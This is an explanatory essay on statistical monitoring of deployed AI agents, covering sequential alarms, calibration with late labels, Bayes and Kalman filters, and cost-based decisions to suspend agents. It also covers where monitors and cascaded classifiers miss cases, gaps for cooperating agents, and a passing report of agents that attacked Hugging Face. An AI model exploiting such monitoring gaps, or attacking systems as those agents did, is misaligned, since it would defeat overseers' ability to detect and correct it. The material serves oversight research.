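Accumulating evidence over several steps doesn't always lead to earlier alarms. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) compares a simple threshold with e-valuator, a method that uses sequential tests. Both use a safety score taken after each step of a model's output. The simple monitor raises an alarm the first time the score falls below the threshold. E-valuator estimates how much more likely the whole series of scores so far would be if the output were unsafe than if it were safe, and raises an alarm when this likelihood ratio is high enough.

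In the first experiment, Claude Haiku 4.5 and the much weaker Mistral-7B attempted mathematics problems, and another model scored each step of their reasoning. The monitors had to flag solutions that would end in a wrong answer. All but one kept their false-alarm rates within the chosen limits. The version of e-valuator with an anytime-valid guarantee exceeded limits of 5% and 10% on Mistral. Its guarantee assumes the exact likelihood ratio, but e-valuator has to estimate this from calibration data, which may explain the failure.

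The e-valuator monitors caught more wrong solutions overall than the threshold monitors, but they raised their alarms later. The threshold monitors raised theirs about halfway through a solution. This comparison of timing has the same weakness as the delays among detected hallucinations, because it includes only the solutions that each monitor caught. If the extra solutions that e-valuator caught were difficult cases that became recognisable only near the end, they would raise its average delay even if it was as fast as the threshold monitors on the others.

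The quality of the score mattered more than the choice of method. With a scoring model trained for the task, the monitors caught nearly all of a set of harmful answers. On conversations in which people had tried to provoke harmful behaviour, the monitors used scores from Llama Guard, a general safety classifier, and caught fewer than 80%. In the mathematics test, Schirmer and colleagues also tried a signal that needs no separate scoring model, the lowest probability that Mistral gave to any token in each step. With a false-alarm limit of about 30%, monitors using this signal caught around half of the wrong solutions, compared with over 90% for those using the scoring model.

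### Calibration data and late labels

The threshold monitors need labelled examples that are exchangeable with the cases in deployment, meaning that nothing except chance distinguishes the two groups. Suppose the company has n safe examples and a threshold would flag k of them. The simpler of the two calibration methods accepts the threshold if

(k + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ ε

where ε is the highest acceptable false-alarm rate. For a limit of 1%, the company needs at least 99 safe examples, and with exactly 99 the threshold can't flag any of them. This guarantee holds on average over possible calibration sets, so a particular set may give a threshold that exceeds the limit. The stricter method allows this only with a small chosen probability, but it needs more data and usually catches fewer unsafe outputs.

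The limit applies to each output, not to the system's whole lifetime. At a million runs a day, a 1% false-alarm rate would still produce about 10,000 false alarms daily.

Schirmer and colleagues also show how to limit the share of unsafe outputs that a monitor misses. Their method requires a representative set of unsafe examples, which a company is unlikely to have. If the company knows only of violations that an earlier classifier flagged, it will calibrate the new monitor on the kinds that are easiest to catch, and the limit will not be guaranteed for other kinds.

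Late labels delay the alarm and can also bias it. If every label arrives ten days late, any alarm comes ten days later than it otherwise would. But reviewers may clear harmless runs in a day and take ten days to confirm a violation. The labels available for recent runs would then make the agents look better than they are. If reviewers instead finish the suspicious runs first, the early labels will contain too many violations and may cause a false alarm that the guarantee doesn't cover. The company can avoid both errors by waiting to use each day's sample until every case in it has a label, though the slowest case then determines the delay.

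Some labels never arrive. Counting those cases as harmless can only lower the measured error rate, so it preserves a limit on false alarms but may hide a real deterioration. If the true error rate rises from 10% to 20% and 40% of the errors never get a label, the measured rate is 12%. A test with a tolerance of 5 percentage points above the normal 10% would probably never raise an alarm, however long it ran.

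A correct alarm can also mean that the calibration data are obsolete. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* warns that overseers may have to suspend the old guarantees after a change and rebuild them from new data. If the company keeps the degraded agents running while people label a new sample, its monitors have no valid false-alarm guarantee during that time.

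## Estimating the current state from noisy and late signals

A CUSUM total above 5 raises an alarm at the invented company, but it doesn't give the probability that the agents are degraded. Managers deciding whether to suspend the agents also want to know that probability for today, even if some of the week's results haven't arrived. They need a belief, which is a probability distribution over the possible states, given all the signals received so far. A filter is a rule that updates the belief each time a signal arrives or time passes.

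### The Bayes filter

For a hidden Markov model, in which a hidden state changes at random and produces a signal each day, the exact rule is the Bayes filter. Its first step predicts how the state may have changed since yesterday. If b(s) is yesterday's belief in state s and T(s′ | s) is the probability of moving from s to s′, the predicted belief is

b⁻(s′) = Σ T(s′ | s) b(s)

where the sum runs over all states s. The second step multiplies the predicted belief in each state by the probability of today's signal o in that state, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

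b(s) = P(o | s) b⁻(s) / Σ P(o | j) b⁻(j)

The company's daily check fires on 10% of days when the agents are normal and 60% of days when they are degraded. Suppose the agents start normal, have a 2% chance of degrading each day, and stay degraded until someone repairs them. On the first day, the predicted belief that they are degraded is 2%. If the check fires, the belief rises to 0.02 × 0.6 / (0.02 × 0.6 + 0.98 × 0.1), or 11%. The table continues the calculation for three firings in a row.

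| Day | Predicted belief in degradation | Belief after the check fires |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 11% |
| 2 | 13% | 47% |
| 3 | 48% | 85% |

A silent fourth day would lower the belief to 71%. After a long run of silent days, it would level off at about 1.6%, because the agents could have degraded since the previous day. Like CUSUM's reset, the prediction step therefore prevents months of good results from outweighing a few bad ones.

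### Late and missing signals

When no signal arrives, the company can still run the prediction step. If its belief in degradation is 1% on Monday and nothing arrives for two days, the probability that the agents are still normal on Wednesday is 0.99 × 0.98², so the belief in degradation rises to 4.9%.

Suppose Monday's result arrives on Wednesday and shows that the check fired. The company should use it to update Monday's belief, which rises from 1% to 5.7%, and then predict two days forward, which gives 9.4%. Treating the result as Wednesday's would give 24%. That is too high because most of Wednesday's prior belief of 4.9% is the chance that the agents degraded after Monday's check, and a later change can't have caused the check to fire on Monday. A late silence is also weaker evidence than a fresh one. Monday's silence would lower Wednesday's belief from 4.9% to only 4.4%, while a silence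 on Wednesday would lower it to 2.2%.

If Monday's result arrives after Tuesday's, the company has to go back to Monday's belief, apply Monday's result and then reapply Tuesday's. To do this, it needs to keep its old beliefs and signals, with their dates. If the belief is 1% before Monday's check, and the check fires on Monday but not on Tuesday, the belief ends at 3.5%. The reverse order gives 13%, because a check that fires after being silent could mean that the agents have just degraded.

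A missing report can be evidence. Suppose degraded agents sometimes crash the logging software, so that the daily report is missing on 20% of degraded days and 2% of normal ones. A missing report is then ten times as likely if the agents are degraded, and it raises the estimated probability that they are degraded from 2% to 17%, which is a larger increase than a firing would produce. If maintenance causes all the gaps and is equally common in both states, a missing report is not evidence about the agents' state, and the company should only predict forward.

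Lateness can be informative in the same way. Of the 1,090 runs the company's classifier flags in a day, 90 are real violations and 1,000 are false alarms. Suppose reviewers close 95% of the false alarms within two days but only 20% of the real violations, which take longer to investigate. After two days, 72 real violations and 50 false alarms are still open. The delay alone has raised the chance that an open case is a real violation from 8% to 59%.

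### The Kalman filter

Some states are quantities, such as the share of tasks that agents get wrong. If the quantity changes linearly from day to day, and its random changes and the measurement errors are both normally distributed (Gaussian), the Bayes filter becomes the Kalman filter. The belief is then also a normal distribution, so the company needs to store only its mean m and variance v.

In the simplest version, the error rate drifts at random with variance q per day, and a daily sample measures it with error variance r. The prediction step leaves the mean unchanged and raises the variance to v⁻ = v + q. When a measurement y arrives, the filter calculates

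K = v⁻ / (v⁻ + r)

and moves the mean to m + K(y − m). The number K, called the gain, is the weight on the new measurement. It is close to 1 when the prediction is much less certain than the measurement, and close to 0 in the opposite case. The new variance is (1 − K)v⁻.

Suppose the error rate typically drifts by 0.5 percentage points a day and each day's sample has a typical error of 1 point. Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, give a formula for the variance at which such a filter settles. With these values, the filter's estimate has a typical error of 0.6 points and the gain is 0.39. If the filter predicts 5% and the sample's error rate is 8%, the new estimate is 5 + 0.39 × 3 = 6.2%. If two daily samples go missing, the gain on the next one rises to 0.53 because the prediction has become less certain.

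The variance settles only if the measurements reveal every part of the state that doesn't fade on its own. In the earlier password example, an overseer who sees only the daily additions never becomes more certain of the total.

The variance also doesn't depend on the measured values. If the true error rate jumps from 5% to 15%, the estimate on that day will be about 8.9%, with a 95% interval of only about ±1.2 points. The estimate's average error shrinks by 39% a day, so the interval will typically exclude the true rate for four days. The normal distribution is a poor choice for very rare violations, since it gives some probability to negative rates.

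### A language model as the source of evidence

The daily check has two known firing rates. Nobody can write down the probability of a particular bundle of emails, logs and tool outputs in each state. Dixon (2026), in *Belief at Risk*, proposes having a language model read the evidence and return a probability q(s) for each state on a fixed list. The filter uses these numbers in place of the likelihoods:

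b(s) ∝ q(s)^η × b⁻(s)

The exponent η, which lies between 0 and 1, controls how much the language model's stated probabilities affect the filter's estimate. At 0 they have no effect, and at 1 they count in full. Dixon assumes that the list of states is complete enough to be useful and that the transition probabilities are constant and favour staying in the same state. He calls the result partly Bayesian because he sets the transition probabilities and η by hand.

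He tested the method on daily prices from 2021 to 2025 for five large American companies and a stock index fund. The hidden states were four market conditions, from "risk-on" to "crisis". The belief in a crisis rose during the tariff turmoil of March and April 2025 and again in June, when Israel and Iran were fighting. This only weakly supports the method because the language model may have learned about these events in training. The paper gives no values for η or the transition probabilities, so it is unclear how much the language model contributed. It also reports no calibration score, and the test tracked the state of a market rather than an AI system.

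Dixon then combines uncertainty, change in belief and potential loss into a risk score:

uncertainty × (1 + change in belief) × average loss on the worst 5% of days

Uncertainty is the entropy of the belief, scaled so that it is 1 when all states are equally likely and 0 when one state is certain. A confident error therefore gets a low score. With two states, a steady belief of 99% in the wrong one scores about a twelfth as much as an even split, for the same potential loss. This low score is hard to reconcile with Dixon's own warning that a confident but mistaken agent can be very risky.

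### Is a stated probability a likelihood?

A likelihood is the probability of the signal given the state. A language model prompted for the probability of each state instead gives the probability of the state given the signal, which also depends on the model's prior for how common each state is. The filter can use this probability in place of the likelihood only if that prior is the same for every state.

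Suppose the daily check fires and the company uses a language model to estimate the probability that the agents are degraded. The model correctly starts from 2% and outputs 11%. The company then enters this output as evidence in its own filter, which also starts from 2%. The odds become (0.11/0.89) × (0.02/0.98), and the estimated probability falls to 0.25%. The firing is evidence of degradation, but the estimate has dropped by a factor of eight because the company counted the rarity of degradation twice.

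Tempering doesn't fix this. With η at 0.5, the belief still falls from 2% to 0.7%, and no positive exponent can raise it above 2%. The company should instead divide the language model's odds by its starting odds, which recovers the correct likelihood ratio of 6. But a language model may not have a consistent starting probability, or may not report it accurately.

The company can more safely treat the stated probability as one more score with unknown error rates. It can take past days whose true state it later established and count how often the language model's answer fell in each range, separately for degraded and normal days. If the answer was above 50% on 40% of degraded days and 5% of normal ones, an answer in that range has a likelihood ratio of 8 in favor of degradation. The company needs verified days of both kinds and has to repeat the count when the language model changes.

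### Beliefs tested on 18 months

The companion paper, Dixon (2026), *Model Validation of Agentic AI Systems*, drops the separate update formula. The language model receives yesterday's belief and the new evidence, and returns today's belief. This makes it harder to find the source of an error, because the transition probabilities and the weight on new evidence are no longer written down.

Dixon tested these beliefs on financial data from June 2024 to June 2026, with 18 roughly monthly decisions. Nobody can observe the true state of the economy, so he assigned each period a label based on later returns. The table compares the average belief in each state with how often its label occurred.

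| State | Average belief | Share of periods |
|---|---|---|
| AI boom | 7.4% | 27.8% |
| Soft landing | 7.5% | 22.2% |
| Inflation shock | 16.5% | 16.7% |
| Recession | 13.6% | 0% |
| Crisis | 55.0% | 33.3% |

Dixon describes the inflation result as almost perfect calibration, but matching averages are a weak test. A forecaster who said 16.5% every month would pass it without distinguishing one month from another.

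The Brier score, a more demanding measure, is the average squared difference between each stated probability and the outcome (1 if the state occurred, 0 if it didn't), so lower scores are better. Dixon's scores for the five states add up to 0.957. Giving every state a 20% chance every month would have scored 0.80, so on these labels the language model's beliefs were less accurate than a uniform guess. With only 18 periods, this could be bad luck. Because the labels are based on later returns, the score also partly measures whether the language model can forecast the stock market.

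The portfolio built on these beliefs still earned the best return for its risk among the six strategies he compared. Good results are therefore poor evidence of accurate beliefs, and a company with no incidents could be just as wrong about its agents.

Dixon suspects that the "crisis" state covered several kinds of uncertainty that had no state of their own. An overseer whose list of states contains only "normal" and "degraded" has the same problem. If the check itself is broken, the filter has to treat the check's alerts as evidence about the agents.

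### CENTRY's hidden causes

CENTRY, a more ambitious proposal, separately estimates the risk from an AI system's data, hardware and model, using only the system's inputs and outputs. It uses these estimates to choose a remedy, such as blocking an unreliable source, limiting computing power or switching to a safer model. It treats the three risks as hidden states that change slowly, and adds a fourth hidden state to track the fast changes of an ordinary interaction.

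At each step, CENTRY predicts the next interaction and calculates its surprise, the negative logarithm of the probability it had assigned to the actual interaction. It then updates its beliefs about the causes, whether or not the surprise was large. Banerjee and Raju note that an unexpected answer can be harmless and a harmful answer can be unsurprising. To learn which behaviour goes with which cause, CENTRY would train on a database of past cases, including experiments, audits and incident investigations.

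Banerjee and Raju demonstrate CENTRY with a worked example whose numbers they chose. An assistant for doctors gives a confident answer about two medicines without citing a source, an event to which CENTRY had given a probability of only 4%. The belief that there is a raised risk is 97.7% for the data, 1.1% for the hardware and 3.6% for the model. CENTRY blocks the doubtful source and requires two approved ones to agree. Because these beliefs are inputs, the example illustrates the calculation but provides no evidence that CENTRY would find the right cause.

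After the intervention, the predicted data risk falls to 2%. This drop also follows from an assumption, because the example's transition model includes a preset value for how much the remedy helps. A company that relied on such a prediction could be reassured before it had any new evidence.

Banerjee and Raju present their division into three risks as a practical way to estimate and budget for risk, and don't claim that behaviour alone can uniquely identify each one's effect. Their theorem on telling the causes apart requires each hidden state to leave a distinct pattern in the observations, and at least as many measured quantities as hidden ones. They acknowledge that this can fail when the effects of data, hardware and model look alike.

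Bad data and a bad model can both raise the same error rate. If that rate is 10 points too high, the filter can estimate the excess precisely, but how it divides the excess between the two causes depends on its assumptions. If the company assumes that data risk has four times the variance of model risk, the filter will attribute 8 points to the data and 2 to the model, even if the model caused all 10. More measurements of the error rate won't change the split.

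Telling causes apart takes a good deal of data even in the best case, where each cause affects different measurements. Banerjee and Raju's formula gives about 40 independent observations as enough to distinguish two causes with 95% confidence if the shift is as large as the typical noise, and about 4,000 if it is a tenth as large. Their guarantee on detection delay is harder to apply, because it assumes that the filter uses the new dynamics from the moment they change, and nobody has told the overseer about the change.

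### Confident errors

A wrong starting belief often does little lasting harm. Banerjee and Raju prove that, under certain stability conditions, two filters that start from different beliefs and receive the same signals will converge. But both filters use the same model of the system, so they can converge on the same wrong answer.

The transition rate is one part of the model that can be wrong. Suppose the company's agents have a 2% chance of degrading each day, but the company assumes 0.01%. After three firings in a row, its belief that they have degraded is 2.5%, when it should be 85%. If the check keeps running, the evidence will make up for this error in about a week. If the check is out of service for a month, the company's belief will rise from zero to only 0.3%, while the true probability reaches 45%. Assuming too high a rate causes the opposite error. At 20% a day, a single firing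 raises the company's belief to 60%.

Companies rarely have enough history to estimate the daily rate of degradation well. Three degradations in 150 normal days suggest a rate of 2%, but the 95% interval runs from about 0.4% to 6%. Across that interval, the probability of degradation after three firings ranges from 51% to 95%. Reporting this range would be more honest than reporting only the 85% that follows from the 2% estimate.

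Treating correlated monitors as independent can produce even more confidence. Suppose the company runs three monitors, each with the same error rates as the daily check, and all three fire on the first day. If their errors are independent, the likelihood ratio is 6 × 6 × 6 = 216, and the belief rises from 2% to 82%. If all three use the same language model and always agree, they count as only one piece of evidence, and the belief should rise to 11%. After a second day on which all three fire, a filter that wrongly assumes independence gives 99.9% instead of 47%.

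The company can test for this on days when it knows the agents were behaving normally. All three monitors would fire on one such day in 1,000 if they were independent, and on one in 10 if they were identical. The company can then use the measured frequency of each combination of results in each state to estimate the agents' state. Tempering also helps, because raising 216 to the power of one-third gives 6, which is exactly right for three identical monitors but too cautious for monitors that sometimes disagree.

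The filter will also overcount the evidence when a network fault makes the check fire for several days. Adding "network fault" to the list of states helps if the company has another signal that can reveal the fault, such as the network's error log.

### Checking beliefs against verified cases

To check whether its beliefs are accurate, the company has to record each one before it learns the truth. Each recorded belief should be based only on signals that had arrived by then. If the company recalculates old beliefs with late reports included, they will look more accurate than the ones its managers held at the time.

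Later, the company establishes the true state on a sample of those days and groups them by belief. If the agents were degraded on only 30 of 50 days with a belief near 80%, the filter was overconfident. The gap is 20 percentage points, and chance would typically move the share by only about 6 if the days were independent. But consecutive days usually aren't independent. Fifty days from one long degradation are closer to one case than to fifty, so the company needs many separate episodes.

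A single score makes it easier to compare filters. Besides the Brier score, Dixon recommends the logarithmic score, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the true state. It penalizes confident errors much more heavily than the Brier score does. A belief of 80% in the wrong state scores 1.6, and a belief of 99.9% scores 6.9. With the Brier score, the second error is only about one and a half times as bad as the first.

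To avoid verification bias, reviewers should sample days at every level of the filter's belief and judge them without knowing what the filter reported. They also need evidence the filter didn't use, because if a monitor is faulty, checking against its own output will repeat its errors.

If the truth takes months to establish, the company can score the filter's forecasts of the next signal in the meantime. When the filter's belief is 85%, the daily check should have about a 52% chance of firing the next day. This test needs no human labels and can reveal a wrong transition rate. It can't show that the filter has identified the right cause, because two causes that produce the same signals also lead to the same forecasts.

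Banerjee and Raju propose testing the belief by deliberately changing one component. Testers might feed the system worse data, restrict its computing power or substitute a less robust model, while keeping everything else as constant as possible. The belief about that component should then rise while the others stay roughly the same. The invented company could run a version of its agents that it knows to be degraded and measure how long the belief takes to change. Such tests provide labels known to be correct, but only for faults that someone thought to create.

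## Deciding when the estimate is uncertain and out of date

Whether to suspend the agents depends on both the estimated probability that they are degraded, here 11%, and how serious each possible mistake would be.

### The cost threshold

Suppose that suspending normal agents would cost the invented company $10,000 in lost work, while leaving degraded agents running until the managers' next meeting would cost $90,000. If b is the belief that the agents are degraded, suspending them has an expected cost of (1 − b) × $10,000, and leaving them running has an expected cost of b × $90,000. More generally, if N is the cost of a needless intervention and M the cost of a missed failure, intervening is cheaper when

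b > N / (N + M)

Here the threshold is 10/(10 + 90) = 10%.

M should include only the harm that intervening now would prevent. If degraded agents do $30,000 of damage a day and the managers meet every three days, M is $90,000. If they met daily, M would be $30,000 and the threshold would rise to 25%, so they could wait for more evidence because they could reconsider sooner.

When the daily check fires once after a long run of quiet days, the belief rises to about 18%. At these costs the company should suspend the agents every time this happens, even though the check fires on 10% of normal days. Managers who find that absurd probably think a needless suspension costs more than $10,000 or a missed failure costs less than $90,000.

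The belief can also pass the threshold when no results arrive. With a 2% daily chance of degradation, a belief of 1% rises to 8.7% after four days without a signal and 10.5% after five. By then the company should suspend the agents or inspect them, even though nobody has seen a sign of trouble.

### What another signal is worth

If the managers believe there is a 10% chance of a degradation, suspending the agents and leaving them running both have an expected cost of $9,000. If the managers first run the daily check and suspend the agents only if it fires, they have a 9% chance of a needless suspension (0.9 × 0.1) and a 4% chance of missing a degradation (0.1 × 0.4). The expected cost is then $900 + $3,600 = $4,500. The check lowers the expected cost of the decision by $9,000 − $4,500 = $4,500, so it is worth up to that amount, which is called its value of information. The table gives the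 same calculation for other signals.

| Signal available before the decision | Value at a belief of 10% |
|---|---|
| Today's check | $4,500 |
| The check from two days ago | $2,800 |
| Two independent checks today | $5,850 |
| A check that fires on 2% of normal days instead of 10% | $5,200 |
| A check that fires on 90% of degraded days instead of 60% | $7,200 |
| Certain knowledge of the agents' state | $9,000 |

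Getting the result two days sooner is therefore worth about $1,700. A second independent check adds $1,350 in value, while one that always agrees with the first adds none. Catching more degradations is worth more than reducing false alarms. The opposite was true of the company's review queue, where violations were so rare that false alarms made up most of the work.

A signal has no value for a decision that it can't change. If the managers' belief is 1%, it rises to only 5.7% when the check fires, so they would leave the agents running whatever the result. Above 20%, they would suspend the agents even if the check didn't fire. The check can affect today's decision only when the belief is between about 1.8% and 20%, although its result may still matter later because the filter carries it forward.

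This also shows when to investigate missing reports. If a manual version of the check costs $2,000, it is worth running from the third day without a signal, two days before the belief reaches the threshold for suspension.

Waiting for information has its own cost if the agents keep running. If today's check took a day to return a result, its value would fall from $4,500 to $2,700, because in the 6% of cases where it would catch a degradation, the agents would do another $30,000 of damage before the result arrived.

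### Correcting on old data

Managers can also adjust restrictions gradually, for example by requiring approval for more kinds of action when violations rise. If they rely on old reports, they may keep correcting a problem they have already fixed.

Suppose the company tolerates 100 violations a day and has 110. Each week, the managers adjust the restrictions by enough to remove the whole excess shown in a two-week-old report. The first correction brings violations down to 100, but the next two reports still show 110, so the managers tighten twice more. Violations fall to 80, and the restrictions now block more harmless work than the company intended. When the reports show violations below 100, the managers loosen the restrictions, again for too long. By the eighth week there are 140 violations a day, and the swings keep growing.

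In general, let x(n) be the deviation from the target in period n, and let each correction remove a fraction k of the deviation measured d periods ago:

x(n + 1) = x(n) − k·x(n − d)

Substituting x(n) = λⁿ gives λᵈ⁺¹ − λᵈ + k = 0. The deviation dies out if every solution λ has absolute value below 1. With no delay, λ = 1 − k, so k must be below 2. With a delay of one period, the equation is λ² − λ + k = 0. When its two solutions are complex, they have the same absolute value and their product is k, so k must be below 1. For a delay of d periods, k must be below 2 sin(π/(4d + 2)), which is 0.62 for d = 2.

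Corrections below this limit can still overshoot before they settle. *New Stability Conditions for Linear Difference Equations using Bohl-Perron Type Theorems* (Berezansky and Braverman, 2009) shows that when the delay d is one period or more, the largest k that avoids oscillation is dᵈ/(d + 1)ᵈ⁺¹.

| Delay in periods | Largest k without oscillation | Settles only if k is below |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 |
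| 1 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.62 |

Managers who want to avoid overshooting should therefore correct only about 15% of the reported excess each week when reports are two weeks old. That is slow if the excess is doing serious harm. A better method is to subtract from the reported excess the expected effect of changes that the reports don't yet reflect. In the example, the managers would then see after the first week that they had already removed the excess. The method requires a good estimate of how much each restriction reduces violations.

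Tightening too much blocks useful work, and loosening too much lets violations through. If violations do more harm than lost work, managers can reasonably tighten quickly on old data but wait for fresh data before they loosen.

The exact limits don't carry over to a real institution. Managers often act in large steps, such as suspending every agent, violations may not fall in proportion to the restrictions, and agents or attackers may adapt to the new rules. Delays also vary. *Distributed delays stabilize negative feedback loops* (2009), a mathematical study of continuous feedback, cites a conjecture that a single fixed delay is the least stable of all delay patterns with the same average. A company whose reports take between one and three weeks may therefore be less prone to swings than the table suggests.

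### The informational viability rule

Marín and Chaudhary (2026), in *Governing What You Cannot Observe*, propose a rule for software that allows or blocks each action as an agent attempts it. The software allows action x only if

S(x) ≥ B̂(x) + ε

S is the agent's estimated capacity to act correctly, B̂ is an estimated bound on the risk that the software can't observe, and ε is a safety margin. They call this the informational viability principle and present it as a design choice, not a theorem.

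The bound is the sum of three terms. The first measures drift, or how far the recent mix of tool calls and transaction outcomes has moved from the usual mix. The second measures whether the system blocks one group of customers much more often than the rest. The third covers suspicious sequences, such as several transfers to one account that are each just below the amount that requires a second approval.

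All three terms come from records that the software has access to. The terms can reveal patterns that a check of one action would miss, but they don't bound the risk from whatever the records leave out. An agent that sends customer data to the wrong recipient, using its normal tools at their normal rates, may leave all three terms unchanged. Marín and Chaudhary acknowledge that their drift measure doesn't cover recipients, destinations or amounts.

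A valid bound may be too loose to be useful. The company that could read only 70% of its chatbot's conversations could conclude only that the true rate of rule-breaking was at most 30.07%. Software that relied on such a bound would block almost everything.

The software they describe applies the rule only loosely. It blocks an action when any of several separate tests fails, and it combines some of the measurements into a health index that they say doesn't equal S − B̂.

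Marín and Chaudhary want the system to err on the side of caution, but the payoffs that tune its drift thresholds don't achieve this. A correct block earns 1.5 points, a correct approval 0.5, a missed anomaly −1 and a false block −2. Blocking a harmful action thus scores 2.5 points more than allowing it, and allowing a harmless one scores 2.5 points more than blocking it, so N and M are equal and the threshold for blocking is 50%. At the invented company's costs, the threshold would be 10%.

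The software learns these thresholds from labels that arrive hours to months after the decision. The theoretical guarantee for this learning requires a stable pattern of delays, and a backlog of investigations during a surge of incidents would disrupt that pattern.

Another part of the system, which reacts to signs of trouble, can tighten thresholds but not loosen them, so an attacker can't trick it into relaxing its defences. This restriction would also stop the swings in the earlier example, but violations would stay at 80 a day and too much harmless work would be blocked until a person intervened.

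Marín and Chaudhary report no measured detection or false-alarm rates. They compare their design with eleven documented agent failures and rate its coverage as high for two, partial for eight and low for one. Coverage is low for agents that work together because the software monitors each agent separately. This is a serious gap because the agents that attacked Hugging Face cooperated on a large scale.

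The paper also works through two examples with assumed numbers. In one, the software blocks the last of five $4,800 transfers, after $19,200 has gone. In the other, a lending agent gradually becomes biased. The health index is projected to reach its limit after 1,219 more decisions, but the agent would break the fairness limit after about 181. A separate measure of bias triggers a response in time. Marín and Chaudhary call the index's forecast conservative, but it overestimates the time left, which is the more dangerous error.

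*Reconstructive Authority Model* (2026) proposes a stricter rule, under which a system must establish its authority to act from what it can observe and fail explicitly when the observations are insufficient. This prevents a missing log from being read as a sign of low risk. However, a routine logging fault could stop harmless work, and the rule does not obviously protect against a record that looks complete but is false.

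### Checks before an action and review afterwards

The case for checking an action before it happens is strongest when nobody can undo it. A missed mistake in an agent's edit to a draft does little lasting harm, because a reviewer can restore the old version. But if the agent publishes medical records, a later review can establish what happened but can't make the records private again. Marín and Chaudhary argue that a wrongly blocked action is reversible because a person can still approve it. This is usually true, but blocking an urgent payment for medical treatment could do permanent harm.

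If human reviewers spent one minute approving each of the company's million daily runs, the company would need about 2,100 reviewers working eight-hour days. It would need about 21 if only the 1% of runs with an irreversible action required approval.

An approval has no value if the reviewer always grants it. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh (2026) argue that people can't intervene effectively unless they understand the agent, can see what it is doing and can control it. They note that developers often find it easier to add a confirmation prompt than to build a usable account of the agent's work.

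Reviewing the work afterwards allows more time but can be laborious. Passi and Singh describe five agents that exchanged 90 messages, totaling 7,230 words, to answer one trivia question about presidents' birthplaces. Reading only the answer would be quicker, but the reviewer can miss a faulty method. In a biology laboratory they studied, an agent that had to average the speeds of several flies used one fly to represent them all, and by chance the result was close enough to pass. The researchers found the mistake only when they examined how the agent had reached its answer.

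A well-chosen check during the run can take much less effort. A researcher in the same laboratory plotted the positions of a fly's left and right legs, which should alternate as it walks. If they didn't alternate in the plot, an earlier step had gone wrong. But the plot could still look plausible if the agent had attached each label to the wrong video frame, so a quick check like this doesn't replace a later review.

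Companies can also limit in advance which files, tools and services an agent can use. These limits don't require a reviewer for each action. But Srikumar and Nguyen point out that they depend on someone predicting the failure. Companies therefore still need monitoring to catch failures that nobody predicted.

Automated monitoring is expensive too. According to Partnership on AI, it can cost about as much as running the agents. Srikumar and Nguyen report that Anthropic cut the extra computing cost of its safety classifiers from 23% to about 1% by running a lightweight check on everything and a more compute-intensive one only on what the first check flagged, but this means the second check is never run on anything the first one misses.

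Outsiders can't yet judge how well after-the-fact review works at the large developers. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* explains that companies test their monitors on invented transcripts of harmful behaviour. Anthropic publishes how often its monitors flag these transcripts, but not how often the transcripts reach a human reviewer, and later filters can discard flagged ones.

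These drawbacks are a reason to reserve human approval for a small number of irreversible actions and use automatic limits and monitoring for the rest. The company still needs to review a random sample of actions afterwards, because people may have misjudged which ones are dangerous.

### Acting early on weak signals

Managers who wait for strong evidence may get it only after the harm is done. OpenAI had three warnings before its agents attacked Hugging Face, and none of them alone showed what was coming. It also helps to build monitoring early. Srikumar and Nguyen argue from experience in cybersecurity that building it after a breach costs more.

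The main objection to acting on weak signals is that most are false alarms. At a threshold of 10%, up to nine in ten interventions could be needless. Frequent false alarms also make real problems easier to miss. Srikumar and Nguyen cite a 71% burnout rate among cybersecurity analysts, who face thousands of alerts a day and routinely miss critical ones. If reviewers become careless, the monitoring system's sensitivity falls, and a threshold based on its old error rates is no longer correct.

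The best response to weak signals is to take small, reversible steps. Suppose the company can block its agents' access to customer records, which costs $2,000 if the agents are normal and prevents half of the $90,000 loss if they are degraded. Blocking access is better than doing nothing once the estimated probability that the agents are degraded exceeds 2/(2 + 45) = 4.3%. This option also raises the threshold for full suspension from 10% to 15%, because suspension would prevent only $45,000 more in losses and cost $8,000 more. Without any reports, the company would block access after two days and suspend the agents after eight. This works only if the managers know which access to block, and they may not be able to work that out from a vague warning.

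Another objection is that a large enough imagined harm can justify almost any intervention. If managers put the cost of a missed failure at $990,000 instead of $90,000, the threshold falls to 1%. The belief stays above that, at about 1.6%, even after a long run of quiet days, so the company would never run its agents. Nobody has good data on the cost of a failure that hasn't happened, and the formula can make a guess look precise.

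However, waiting also implies a judgement about costs, even if nobody states it. Managers who act only when they are 90% sure act as if a needless suspension were nine times as bad as a missed failure. They can write down a range for each cost and see whether the decision changes within it. If a missed failure could cost anywhere from $40,000 to $190,000, the threshold for suspension lies between 5% and 20%. Wherever the cost falls in that range, suspension is justified at a belief of 47% but not at 2%. At 11%, the decision depends on the actual cost, and another check is probably worth its price.
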